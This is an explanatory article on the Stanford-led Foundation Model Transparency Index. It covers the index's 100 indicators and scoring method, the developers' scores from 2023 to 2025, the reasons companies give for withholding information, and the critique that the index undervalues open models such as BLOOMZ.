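# The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the debate over scoring AI developers' disclosures

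## What the index measures and how companies have scored

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on how much they tell the public about their most important models. Each developer gets a score out of 100, with one point available for each of 100 yes-or-no questions about disclosure, called indicators. Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) run the index with colleagues at MIT, Princeton and, for the latest round, Berkeley. They released the first edition in October 2023, the second in May 2024 and the third on 9 December 2025, when Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) announced it in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). A five-person advisory board, which includes the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, comments on the design, according to the official results page,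 Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

A foundation model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Meta's Llama, is a large AI model that is trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Some developers let anyone download the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface. Developers can release a model's weights without its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source asks for. Many developers also publish a model card, a document that describes a model and usually reports some test results. Developers decide what to include in the card,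 and they often leave out facts as basic as the model's size.

The team began the index because it saw the industry growing more secretive as its products spread. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) compared the trend to social media, where companies said little about how they moderated content or shared user data, and the public learned of the consequences afterwards, as in the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Its main example was GPT-4. In the model's technical report, OpenAI declined to give its size and architecture, the hardware and computing power behind it, or how it had built the dataset. Rishi Bommasani, the first author, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that companies in the field were becoming less transparent. Many people had already complained about this, but almost nobody had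 evidence of what each company disclosed. The team therefore used a composite index, a social science method that adds up many small measurements into one number, as the United Nations' Human Development Index does for countries.

### What the 100 questions cover

The indicators fall into three domains. The upstream domain covers the data, human labour, computing power, energy and money used to build the model. The model domain covers the model itself, including its size, design, abilities and risks, and the tests the developer ran. The downstream domain covers distribution and use, including the rules users must follow, how many people use the model and where they live. The domains had 32, 33 and 35 indicators respectively in 2023 and 2024, and 34, 30 and 36 in 2025.

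The indicators changed much more than those totals suggest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from older ones and added 55 new ones, on subjects such as synthetic training data and whistleblower protection. Some requirements also became stricter. Under the old rules, a developer could earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, even one as vague as "text generation". To earn the equivalent point in 2025, it had to list the capabilities it had specifically aimed for in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. Scores from 2024 and 2025 are therefore not quite comparable.

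### How the team arrives at a score

The team first picks companies with prominent models, and tries to vary the type of company, the kind of model and the country. It scored ten companies in 2023. For the 2024 edition it approached 19 and scored the 14 that agreed to take part. In 2025 it approached 23 and scored 13, including its first Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It left out non-profit and academic developers in 2025, as well as companies that had released no foundation model that year.

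Each company's score is based on a single flagship model. The team chose the flagships in 2023. Since 2024, participating companies have chosen their own, with guidance to consider the resources spent on a model, its capabilities and its effect on society. In 2025, OpenAI's flagship was o3, Google's was Gemini 2.5 and IBM's was Granite 3.3. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that a company could nominate whichever of its models it had documented best, and that outsiders have no sure way to tell.

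Information is then gathered into a transparency report for each company, with an answer for each indicator. Two members of the team separately read the report and mark every indicator yes or no. They agreed on 85.2% of the marks in 2023, 85.3% in 2024 and 89.4% in 2025, when they disagreed on 138 of 1,300 marks and settled those by discussion. These raw percentages slightly overstate the scorers' reliability, because two people who said yes at random 41% of the time, roughly the 2025 average, would still agree on about half the indicators. But 89% is well above half, so the written criteria evidently leave most cases clear.

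The company then sees its marks and can contest them. In 2023, companies had two weeks to do so. All ten replied, and eight disputed at least some scores. Later rounds involved longer exchanges by email and video call, in which companies could also add new disclosures. In 2025, companies corrected, clarified or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators on average. The average score rose by 9.71 points between the first marking and the final one, so almost a quarter of the final average came from this stage. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

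The last step is to add up the points. All indicators have equal weight and there are no half points, so publishing a change log adds as much to a company's score as fully disclosing the energy used in training. In the first two editions, the scorers usually rounded up when a disclosure seemed worth half a point.

One of the 2025 indicators gives developers a point for naming whoever supplied the machines that trained their model. Nine of the 13 developers earned it. Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta and xAI stated that they had used their own computing clusters, while AI21 Labs and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, named outside suppliers such as Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI did not earn the point. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025. The scorers credit only what a company states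 explicitly, even if the answer is common knowledge, so that anyone could repeat the scoring and reach the same result.

The other indicator concerns licensed data, which a developer pays for or otherwise gets permission to use. To earn this point, a company must disclose its five largest sources by volume, and only IBM did. Journalists have reported licensing deals, including Google's with Reddit and OpenAI's with the picture agency Shutterstock, but the index counts only official company communications. Neither Google nor OpenAI gave the team a list of the licensed sources behind its flagship model.

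### Who writes the report

The most important change in procedure concerns who gathers the information. In 2023 the team searched company websites and papers itself, following a fixed protocol. In 2024 it asked developers to write their own transparency reports, and all 14 did. In 2025 only seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team went back to searching for information on the other six because it did not want to leave out companies as important as Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek.

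For those six it also ran a search agent, a program built on Anthropic's Claude 4 that could make up to ten web searches per indicator. The agent found information that the human searchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on an average of eight. It was good at finding scattered policy pages but poor at searching long technical documents. Some of its results were irrelevant, so team members checked them by hand, and they alone decided the scores.

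A company that writes its own report can disclose information that a search would not find. Stanford CRFM (2024) reported that developers disclosed new information for about 17 indicators each, on average, in that year's reports. Bommasani and colleagues (2024) calculated that this information added 14.2 points to the average score, a large part of that year's increase from 37 to 58. Writer, for example, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, with emissions equivalent to 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. About half of Writer's points that year came from new disclosures.

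In 2025, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that did not averaged 25. Companies that decline to write a report may be less forthcoming in general, which probably explains part of the gap. Wan and colleagues tested this on six indicators that a report cannot affect, because a company earns the point only by making something public, such as its code or terms of use. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of those six points, and the others averaged 3.5. The second group therefore does disclose less, but the difference is far smaller than the overall scores suggest. Mistral and xAI scored low partly because they did not take part.

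### The scores

The table gives scores out of 100. A dash means that the team did not score the developer in that edition.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
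| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Index team |
| Hugging Face and partners | 53 | 85 | – | – |
| Aleph Alpha | – | 75 | – | – |
| Microsoft | – | 62 | – | – |
| Stability AI | 47 | 58 | – | – |
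| Adept | – | 33 | – | – |
| **Mean of all developers scored** | **37** | **58** | **40.69** | |

Cohere and Inflection were also scored, but only in 2023. Cohere scored near the mean, and Inflection scored 25 or less. The 2024 figures for Aleph Alpha, Microsoft and Stability AI are derived from the team's reported means and standard deviation. For 2025, Wan and colleagues give 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but the table uses the scores that match their stated mean.

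Every company scored in both 2023 and 2024 improved, by 19 points on average, although OpenAI gained only one point. Of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, most fell and only IBM and Writer improved. IBM's 95 is the index's highest score so far, ten points above the record set in 2024 by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and its partners for the code-writing model StarCoder.

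The largest falls have identifiable causes, at least in part. Mistral dropped 37 points and lost all 15 of its upstream points. Its 2024 flagship, Mistral 7B, was an open-weight model, while its 2025 flagship, Medium 3, is closed. Meta dropped 29 points and lost ground in all three domains. It published a long technical report for Llama 2, the model behind its 2023 and 2024 scores, but none for Llama 4. Among the six companies scored every time, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and now rank last and second to last. The three leaders of 2025 all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers ask harder questions than consumers do, because a firm that builds a product on someone else's model also takes on that model's risks.

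### What companies disclose and what they keep back

Total scores have varied widely from one edition to the next, but the subjects companies disclose least about have hardly changed. In 2025 the average company earned 27% of the upstream points, 46% of the model points and 49% of the downstream points. The lowest-scoring subject was the make-up of the training data (its size, languages and topics, and whether outsiders can inspect or recreate it), where the average was 15% and eight of the 13 companies scored zero. The average was 25% for data on usage, 26% for computing power, and 29% for impact, which covers who uses the model and in which products.

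Scores in the first edition followed a similar pattern. Bommasani and colleagues found in 2023 that developers averaged 20% on data, 17% on computing power and 11% on impact. The computing power average rose to 51% in 2024, when six companies released new figures on the amount of computation they had used, but much of that gain has since been lost. AI21 Labs published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and withheld all three for its 2025 model. Ten of the 13 companies in 2025 disclosed none of the key facts about the environmental impact of training. Only IBM and Writer said what their models had cost to build, about $10 million for IBM's and between $7 million and $8 million for Writer's.

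Companies disclose far more about release and the rules of use. The average score was 69% both for how a model is released and updated and for acceptable use policies, which set out what customers may and may not do. All 13 companies published terms of use and a change log, and stated who may use the model and for what. Twelve of the 13 published evaluations of what their model can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. None adequately reported how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorization. Companies also disclose less about risks than about capabilities.

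Companies disclose some subjects more readily than others for practical reasons. Terms of use protect a developer in court and change logs help its customers, so a company would publish both even if the index did not exist. Publishing a list of training data can invite a lawsuit. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors. Companies treat computing power as a competitive advantage. They also have limited information about usage, because a developer that sells through other firms may not know what the final users do.

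These pressures cannot be the whole explanation, because companies that face them behave very differently. IBM won all 34 upstream points in 2025, while Midjourney and Mistral won none. Wan and colleagues conclude that organisational choice is a core factor. That seems right but incomplete, because the choice was probably easier for IBM than for some of the others. IBM's $10 million model is small, and the developers whose models rank highest for computing power in outside estimates disclose the least about it.

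## The authors' case and how developers responded

The index team claims that scoring companies repeatedly shows how their practices change. Wan and colleagues point out that most other long-running measures in AI track either benchmark results, which describe the technology, or revenue, which can be measured in any industry. The team also believes that publishing the scores pushes companies to disclose more.

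In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues explained how they expected published scores to push companies to disclose more. A score would draw attention to a company's secrecy, making it easier for journalists, investors, customers and governments to press for disclosure. The indicators would give the company specific targets, and employees who already favoured disclosure could use the score to argue their case internally.

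They cited two precedents. The first is an index that ranked 26 large technology companies on free expression and privacy. Lauren Kogen read its internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded in 2022 that the index had clear influence. The second is a 2017 audit that found face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii worked much better for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini found that all three companies had narrowed the gaps considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had gaps about as large as the original three had in 2017. This comparison is unusually good evidence because the two unaudited companies give some idea of what would have happened without an audit.

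Measuring change requires asking the same questions every time, which in practice conflicts with asking harder ones to push companies further. The team kept all 100 indicators for the 2024 edition, then rewrote or replaced 91 of them for 2025.

### What companies disclosed in 2024

The 2024 edition offers the best test of the claim about influence. The team labelled each answer in that year's reports as new or already public. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), for example, it marked the size of IBM's training data, 2.5 trillion tokens (short units of text), as already public. It counted 233 pieces of new information from the 14 developers, covering an average of 16.6 indicators each. Bommasani and colleagues found that at least four developers released new information on each of 26 indicators.

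The largest share concerned data labour, the work of people who write or label training data. The average score on this subject rose from 17% to 50%, but much of the rise came from companies saying that they had no such workers. Microsoft, Mistral and the partnership behind StarCoder all said they used no data labour from outside their own organisations. The other 11 developers averaged 36%, which implies that these three received full marks, or seven points each. Their statements are useful, but readers can't learn from them how the industry treats the people it does hire. Among the developers that disclosed using outside workers, only Stability AI published the workers' wages.

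The disclosures about computing power had more substance. Six companies released figures on the amount of computation, four gave new information on how long training took, four on energy use, and two on carbon emissions. Several companies also explained how they enforce their rules for users. Amazon said it looks for abuse automatically, may ask suspected customers for information, and can suspend those who do not comply. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-generated text because the tool was inaccurate.

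Companies disclosed much less about other subjects. The average score for giving outsiders access to training data fell from 20% to 7%. Every developer scored zero on four of the indicators about a model's impact, such as which industries it affects and where its users live.

### Whether the index caused the disclosures

The new disclosures came after the first edition, but the timing alone does not show that the index caused them. To isolate its effect, researchers would need a control group of similar companies that the team had not scored or contacted. Other things changed over the same months. For instance, the White House and the G7 had drawn up voluntary codes that called on developers to publish transparency reports.

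The team had also changed its method. Without the new information, the 14 developers would have averaged about 44 points, seven more than the 2023 average. About a third of the 2024 rise must therefore have other causes, such as companies pointing to public documents that the team's own search had missed in 2023. Cohere and Inflection, which the team had scored in 2023, declined to take part in 2024, so the second average covers only developers willing to answer 100 questions.

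The six developers that the team scored for the first time in 2024 are the closest thing to a control group. They averaged 57.5 points, about one point less than the eight it had scored before. If public scores in 2023 had pushed companies to disclose more, the eight should have been further ahead. The comparison is rough, because three of the six newcomers had open-weight flagships, which tend to score higher, compared with three of the other eight, and all six could read the 2023 indicators before they were scored. Still, it suggests that asking companies for a report did more to increase disclosure than having scored them the year before.

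Bommasani and colleagues conclude only that the index "likely contributes" to greater transparency alongside other pressures, and they call the causes of corporate behaviour notoriously hard to pin down. That seems about right, though it is hard to dispute that some facts became public because the team asked for them. AI21 Labs, for example, released its first model card for its flagship, Jurassic-2, during the 2024 process.

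A study of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their model weights from theft found that, by the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about how they were doing so. In the index's 2025 edition, eight of the 13 companies earned the point for describing their precautions. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to disclosures that companies made for the index.

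Such disclosures do not always last. AI21 Labs, for one, had stopped giving energy and emissions figures by the next edition.

### How much of the 2025 fall is real

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Stanford HAI announced this as a decline in transparency but asked readers to keep the change of criteria in mind. A few months later, its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) described the result as a decline in 2025 after an improvement in 2024.

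Only nine indicators stayed the same, which makes it hard to read the lower scores as a decline in transparency. Stricter criteria would lower scores even if no company changed its behaviour. But some of the changes made points easier to earn. Companies now had to name only their five largest data sources, not all of them. They could also earn a point by stating that they lacked a piece of information and naming the firm that held it, such as a cloud provider that knew how much energy training had used.

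The change in which companies were scored matters even more. The five developers that dropped out after 2024 had averaged 63 points, and the four that joined in 2025 averaged 22. The average for the nine developers in both editions fell six points, from 55 to 49, while the overall average fell 17. Two of those nine, Anthropic and Mistral, had stopped writing their own reports, which tends to lower a score. The average for the seven that wrote reports both times fell only two points, because large gains by IBM and Writer nearly offset the losses of the other five.

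The averages hide large differences between companies, though. Seven of the nine scored lower than before. Four of them lost between two and nine points, which stricter questions could easily explain. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Stricter questions are a less convincing explanation for these larger drops, because IBM gained 31 points on the same questions.

The best evidence of a real decline comes from comparing what a company said on the same subject in both years. Wan and colleagues give several examples:

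| Company | Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI | Supplier of computing power | Microsoft Azure | Not disclosed |
| Meta | Training hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | Type of chip and total hours of use, but not the number of chips |
| Amazon | Handling of new versions | Promised customers notice and time to switch | Said that it does not publish its versioning rules |

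Some companies' disclosures also became vaguer. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 described how reviewers and automated systems looked for misuse, and how the company warned, suspended or banned users who repeatedly broke the rules. Its documentation for o3 gives far less detail, mentioning for instance that the model can refuse to generate an image if a request may violate OpenAI's policies. AI21 Labs used to give exact numbers for two types of chip and now gives an approximate total, but this did not affect its score.

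These examples do not depend on the average or on which companies took part. The older facts are still public, but the companies chose not to publish the equivalent for a newer model. The examples show that companies cut back, but not how often. A full count of gains and losses across all 81 possible comparisons (nine companies on nine unchanged indicators) would be more informative than the fall in the average.

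Reporting from outside the index also suggests that Google became less open. Fortune (2025) reported that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, although it had signed a pledge at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major new models. Google eventually published the documents, but British lawmakers criticized the delay, according to Stanford HAI. Several of the largest developers probably did become less open in 2025, but the 17-point fall is a poor measure of how much.

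### Why companies stay out or hold back

Developers' participation has fallen more clearly than their scores. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the team contacted wrote reports. In 2025, seven of 23 did, and all seven had taken part the year before. Microsoft, which had scored 62 in 2024, declined, as did Apple, Nvidia, Adobe, Baidu, Cohere and 01.AI. Stability AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI did not reply.

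Wan and colleagues list three of the reasons that unnamed companies gave for refusing to write a report. One said that it did not consider itself an AI developer. Another said that its team was too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a company that sells to businesses, which is odd because the three top scorers all do so. Anthropic refused to write a report but discussed its scores at length with Wan and colleagues, who say they cannot tell whether the company put in more or less effort than in 2024.

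Companies that took part still left many questions unanswered, and some could not easily have answered them. In 2024, several told the team that they did not have the information and that it would be expensive to produce. Others needed it from a cloud provider or from the businesses using their model. Large companies had to consult lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives before disclosing anything. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, said that German copyright law required it to delete training data after use, so it could not give outsiders access.

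In other cases, companies had the information and chose to keep it. Google gave the most detailed defence of this choice in 2025. It acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose the information behind 30 indicators, and for some of them it explained why:

- **Training data.** Disclosure could help attackers "poison" the data, by planting harmful material in sources that they expect Google to collect.
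- **Computing power and architecture.** Disclosure could reveal trade secrets and help outsiders reverse-engineer the model.
- **Environmental impact.** The industry has no standard method of reporting it.
- **Cost.** The figures are highly confidential business information.

Google argues that disclosing a single figure about computing power might be harmless but that several together would reveal its approach. The arithmetic supports this. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per weight in the model for each token of data, so anyone who knows two of the three quantities (total calculations, weights and tokens) can estimate the third. IBM and Writer disclosed everything the index covers on computing power, but neither is competing to build the most powerful model, so they probably risked less by doing so.

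The argument about poisoning applies to fewer disclosures. It is a reason not to name websites that Google will visit again, but it hardly explains withholding the total size of the data or the mix of languages, and Google earned no points for either. Google and Anthropic both described in general terms how they guard against model theft, despite security concerns. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that companies can often disclose enough to earn a point without putting themselves at risk.

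Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property. That may well be true for some of them, but readers cannot tell which information is valuable and which would merely be inconvenient to share. For 33 indicators, Amazon acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose the information.

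The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have since endorsed openness. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, quotes Sam Altman as wanting OpenAI to "be extremely transparent", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as writing that the public deserves to know what is going on. Ritchie proposes that they start by publishing how much computation they use to train each model, a number they already have. Neither company earned any of the nine points for computing power in the index's 2025 edition.

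IBM has publicized its results. When it scored 64 in May 2024, fourth among the 14 developers, IBM (2024) called its Granite model one of the most transparent language models in the world. On the day the 2025 edition appeared, IBM Research announced that Granite had topped Stanford's list, and the company now advertises the ranking on its product page *Granite trust, safety and security*. The index's authors hoped to create this kind of incentive, although so far it has worked best on a company that was already marketing itself as transparent.

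### Why business suppliers lead and the largest developers sit in the middle

Wan and colleagues classified companies as business-facing if they offered a programming interface but no mobile app, consumer-facing if they offered only an app, and hybrid if they offered both. The four business-facing companies (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 points in 2025. The seven hybrids averaged 30, and the two consumer-facing companies, Meta and Midjourney, 23.

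Some companies' accounts support the authors' explanation that business customers ask harder questions. Several companies told the team in 2024 that they took part because customers had asked about transparency. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, IBM manager Heiko Ludwig says the pitch to customers has always been to show them "how the sausage is made". IBM also says it avoided copyrighted content when collecting data, which makes disclosure less risky for it than for a company facing lawsuits.

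One weakness of this explanation is that business customers can get information privately. Some developers told the team that they share more with customers than they can publish, and the index counts only what is public. Customers' need for information therefore leads to a high score only if the company also sees some advantage in publishing it.

Companies that sell to businesses can also meet some indicators more easily. One indicator covers which of a company's products supply user data for training. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* shows that IBM earned the point by stating that, as a business-facing company, it does not train Granite on its customers' prompts. A company that does train on its users' conversations has to list the main sources.

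Five of the largest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, scored between 31 and 46. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies building the most advanced models. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. They tend to score poorly on disclosing how they built their models and better on usage rules and other policies, which they have the staff to write. The authors considered whether the forum coordinates its members' disclosures and know of no evidence that it does.

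Thirteen companies are too few to establish why business-facing companies scored higher than hybrids. Part of the gap may come from who wrote the reports, since all four business-facing companies wrote their own and only two of the seven hybrids did. But among the seven companies that wrote their own reports, the four business-facing ones still averaged 68, compared with 36 for Google, Meta and OpenAI. The three highest scorers are also the only ones of those seven outside the Frontier Model Forum. They might lead because they serve business customers, or because they are not racing to build the most powerful models and so have fewer valuable secrets to protect.

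Only Amazon helps to separate the two explanations, because it is both business-facing and a member of the forum. It scored 39, close to Google and OpenAI and far below IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. That favours the second explanation, but the evidence is one company's score in one year. The authors also compared companies by region, by whether they release their weights and whether they signed a European code of practice. With so many ways of dividing 13 companies, some large gaps would probably appear by chance.

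## The objection that the index undervalues open models

Many AI researchers define transparency more narrowly than the index does. To them, a model is transparent if its makers release the weights, the training data and the means of testing it, so that others can examine the model and repeat the work. By that standard, two scores in the first edition were oddly close. BLOOMZ, a language model that anyone could download along with its training data, scored 53, while GPT-4, whose size OpenAI kept secret, scored 48.

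Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron disputed this result in a long critique dated 26 October 2023, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023). The first version appeared in a newsletter, and EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, hosts a corrected one. All four disclosed that they had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had. BLOOMZ came out of BigScience, a collaboration led by Hugging Face. Four of the model's 19 authors were from Hugging Face and three from EleutherAI. The critics therefore had a stake in the score, but they probably also knew the model's documentation better than the index team did.

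The critics' central claim was that the index grades how well a company documents a commercial service. They distinguished a model, a research product that its makers create once, describe in papers and release under a licence, from a service, which a company runs for customers with terms of use, moderators and perhaps several models. Questions such as whether banned users can appeal make sense only for a service. The critics thought such a scorecard would be extremely useful to customers, but they objected to presenting it as a measure of how transparent models are. They also feared that companies would write paperwork to raise their scores.

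### Where BLOOMZ and GPT-4 earned their points

The table groups the 100 indicators of 2023 by subject. The scores come from *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the first paper. The table includes Meta's Llama 2, another open-weight model, which ranked first that year.

| Subject | Points available | BLOOMZ | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
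|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and data labour | 21 | 16 | 4 | 7 |
| Computing power | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Methods and model basics | 10 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Access to the model | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Capabilities and limitations | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Risks, safeguards and trustworthiness | 14 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| Rules for users and for model behaviour | 8 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Everything else | 29 | 16 | 15 | 17 |
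| **Total** | **100** | **53** | **48** | **54** |

The critics were especially annoyed that GPT-4 received half the points for methods and model basics. OpenAI earned them by stating the kinds of input and output the model handles, publishing a central document about it, and describing its training stages and their objectives. The company earned nothing for the model's components, size or architecture. The critics called the disclosed details trivial and wrote that an index made by researchers would give GPT-4 a zero. In the corrected version they added that regulators might give it a little more, though far less than 48. Bommasani and colleagues concede part of this and call the questions about input and output "very generous".

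GPT-4's overall score came close to BLOOMZ's because of two groups of indicators, one on risks and one on rules. GPT-4 earned 14 of the 22 points in these groups, and BLOOMZ earned one. On the other 78 indicators, BLOOMZ led by 52 to 34.

The scores on the risk questions do little to support the argument about services. Llama 2 earned almost as many of those points as GPT-4, so releasing the weights did not prevent Meta from testing its model for risks and describing them. The critics also object that writing about possible harm is not transparency. They compare it to a gun company handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. The comparison works against a question that rewards a mere list of risks, but less well against one that asks for test results, because a gun company that knew its guns misfired and didn't disclose it would be hiding something.

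The questions about rules are a better example of bias. In 2023, the three developers with open weights averaged two of the eight points, and the seven with closed models averaged 3.3. The average gap was little more than one point, but BLOOMZ scored five points lower than GPT-4 on these questions.

### Whether BLOOMZ deserved 85

The critics rescored BLOOMZ at 87%, which they later corrected to 85%. Some of the extra points come from facts that they say the team overlooked. One indicator covered who owned the computers used for training. The critics say that this information was in the BLOOMZ paper and that the model's documentation linked to the paper at the very start. If so, BLOOMZ should have received the point, because the index's rules gave credit for information that the documentation explicitly pointed to. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues list research papers among the sources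 they searched.

The training data is a harder case. BigScience made BLOOMZ by training an earlier model, BLOOM, on additional data. Bommasani and colleagues praise the records that Hugging Face kept of who created BLOOM's data, but they gave no credit because they found no equivalent for the data added later. They treated environmental impact the same way. Researchers had measured BLOOM's footprint in detail, including the power its hardware used while idle, but nobody had published the extra impact of turning it into BLOOMZ. The critics say that the added data was in fact documented, in pages linked from the model card. They also say that the team should have scored BLOOM, the project's real flagship. They have a good case on that last point, because BLOOM's records probably cover most of what went into BLOOMZ. The team has since let participating developers choose their own flagship.

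Another group of disputed points concerns BLOOMZ's licence, which restricts how people may use the model. The critics think the licence should have earned BLOOMZ at least seven more points. BLOOMZ lost exactly seven of the eight points for rules. The licence may well set out who can use the model and for what, but it is less obvious how it could cover whether users can appeal a penalty, and the critics themselves call questions of that kind nonsensical for a research project.

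Finally, the critics identify more than ten questions that cannot apply to a freely downloadable research model. BigScience could not know how many people BLOOMZ affected or what share of its applications belonged to each industry. Hugging Face would have had to monitor people secretly to find out, which the critics say would violate users' trust and might not be possible.

Bommasani and colleagues answer that a developer can usually earn a point by stating that it does not do something. They write that open developers can be fully transparent by stating clearly how far they monitor use. They also told the critics that they would award points to a developer that disclosed that it did not store or sell user data. The critics replied that researchers cannot be expected to foresee and deny every possible accusation. That was a fair complaint in 2023, because BigScience had released BLOOMZ before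 the questions existed, and developers who contested their scores could cite only what had been public by 15 September. The complaint is much weaker for a company that now writes its own report knowing the questions.

These questions also hurt open models less than the critics suggest. BLOOMZ and GPT-4 each earned one of the seven points for impact, because OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about its users either. The critics say that BLOOMZ failed seven of ten questions that presume a company is collecting user data, but the index had only three questions specifically on protecting such data, and BLOOMZ earned points on two of them. The critics must have counted questions on other subjects, such as usage statistics.

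The official score was probably too low, but 85% looks too generous. Leaving out ten questions that BLOOMZ failed would raise its score only to 59%. To reach 85% with every question left in, the critics would have to award 32 of the 47 points that it missed. In the first version of their critique, Lambert and the other critics also wrongly complained that BLOOMZ had lost points for not disclosing the wages and locations of its data workers, although it had received both points. They later removed the passage but left in a sentence that refers to it.

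StarCoder, another openly released model, scored 85 in 2024 on the same questions, so an open model could score high. But its developers had to answer the questions one by one, and the critics thought the index overvalued this kind of paperwork.

### How many points openness earns

Outsiders can use a model's weights to test what its developer claims about it, and its training data to look for copyrighted or private material or for test questions the model has already seen. The critics regard releasing the weights and the data as the two most fundamental parts of transparency. By their count, the two releases were worth three of the index's 100 points in 2023, one for the weights and two for the data.

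They had first written that the index did not reward open weights at all. The authors pointed out that a developer with open weights could earn points on six indicators:

- full access to the model
- a procedure for granting access
- "black box" access, meaning that outsiders can send the model queries without seeing inside it
- a system for numbering versions
- a change log
- a policy for retiring old versions

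The critics corrected their post, and EleutherAI's version says they regret the oversight. But they also checked the other five indicators and found that GPT-4 had earned all of them. Only the point for full access required open weights.

This is the critics' strongest argument, and Bommasani and colleagues partly agree, writing that the release of weights, data and code "may be significantly underweighted" given its broader effects on transparency. In 2023 the typical open developer beat the typical closed one on 28 indicators and lost on only six, but open developers earned most of those points through documentation. The critics estimate that a team that released everything with little explanation could have scored as low as 30.

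By the critics' method of counting, the 2025 edition awards two points directly for openness, down from three. One indicator covers open weights, and another covers whether any third party has direct access to the training data, which two indicators previously covered.

The team did become stricter about whether outsiders can repeat a developer's work. A company now earns a point for releasing the code to train and run its model, and another for describing its data in enough detail for others to recreate it. Three more points depend on publishing the code and prompts behind its tests. In 2023, OpenAI got credit for reproducible tests of GPT-4's capabilities under a standard that Wan and colleagues now call unclear. The two companies that met the new standard for capability tests in 2025, AI21 Labs and IBM, both have open weights. The critics had called openly released evaluation procedures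 a core part of transparency, so this change partly met their objection.

### Overlapping questions and changed scores

The critics also accused the team of asking several questions about one topic, which gives that topic extra weight. They gave three examples, and the 2023 marks support two of them. One is a pair of questions about whether outsiders could search the training data and whether they could access it directly. The other pair covers tests for unintentional harm and whether outsiders could repeat those tests. Within each pair, each of the ten developers got the same mark on both questions, so the second question added no new information about them.

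The overlap sometimes helped open models, however. Only BLOOMZ and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 2 earned the data access points, and each earned two where a single question would have given them one. When the team merged overlapping questions for 2025, it removed some double counting but also one of the few advantages of open data.

Critics also complained that the team had not reported how much scores changed when companies contested them. According to the journal version, the eight companies that objected contested an average of 8.75 marks each and gained an average of 1.25 points, so 70 objections produced a net gain of about ten points. That is too little to have changed the overall picture. But the critics also asked the team to publish each change with the argument for it and the name of whoever approved it.

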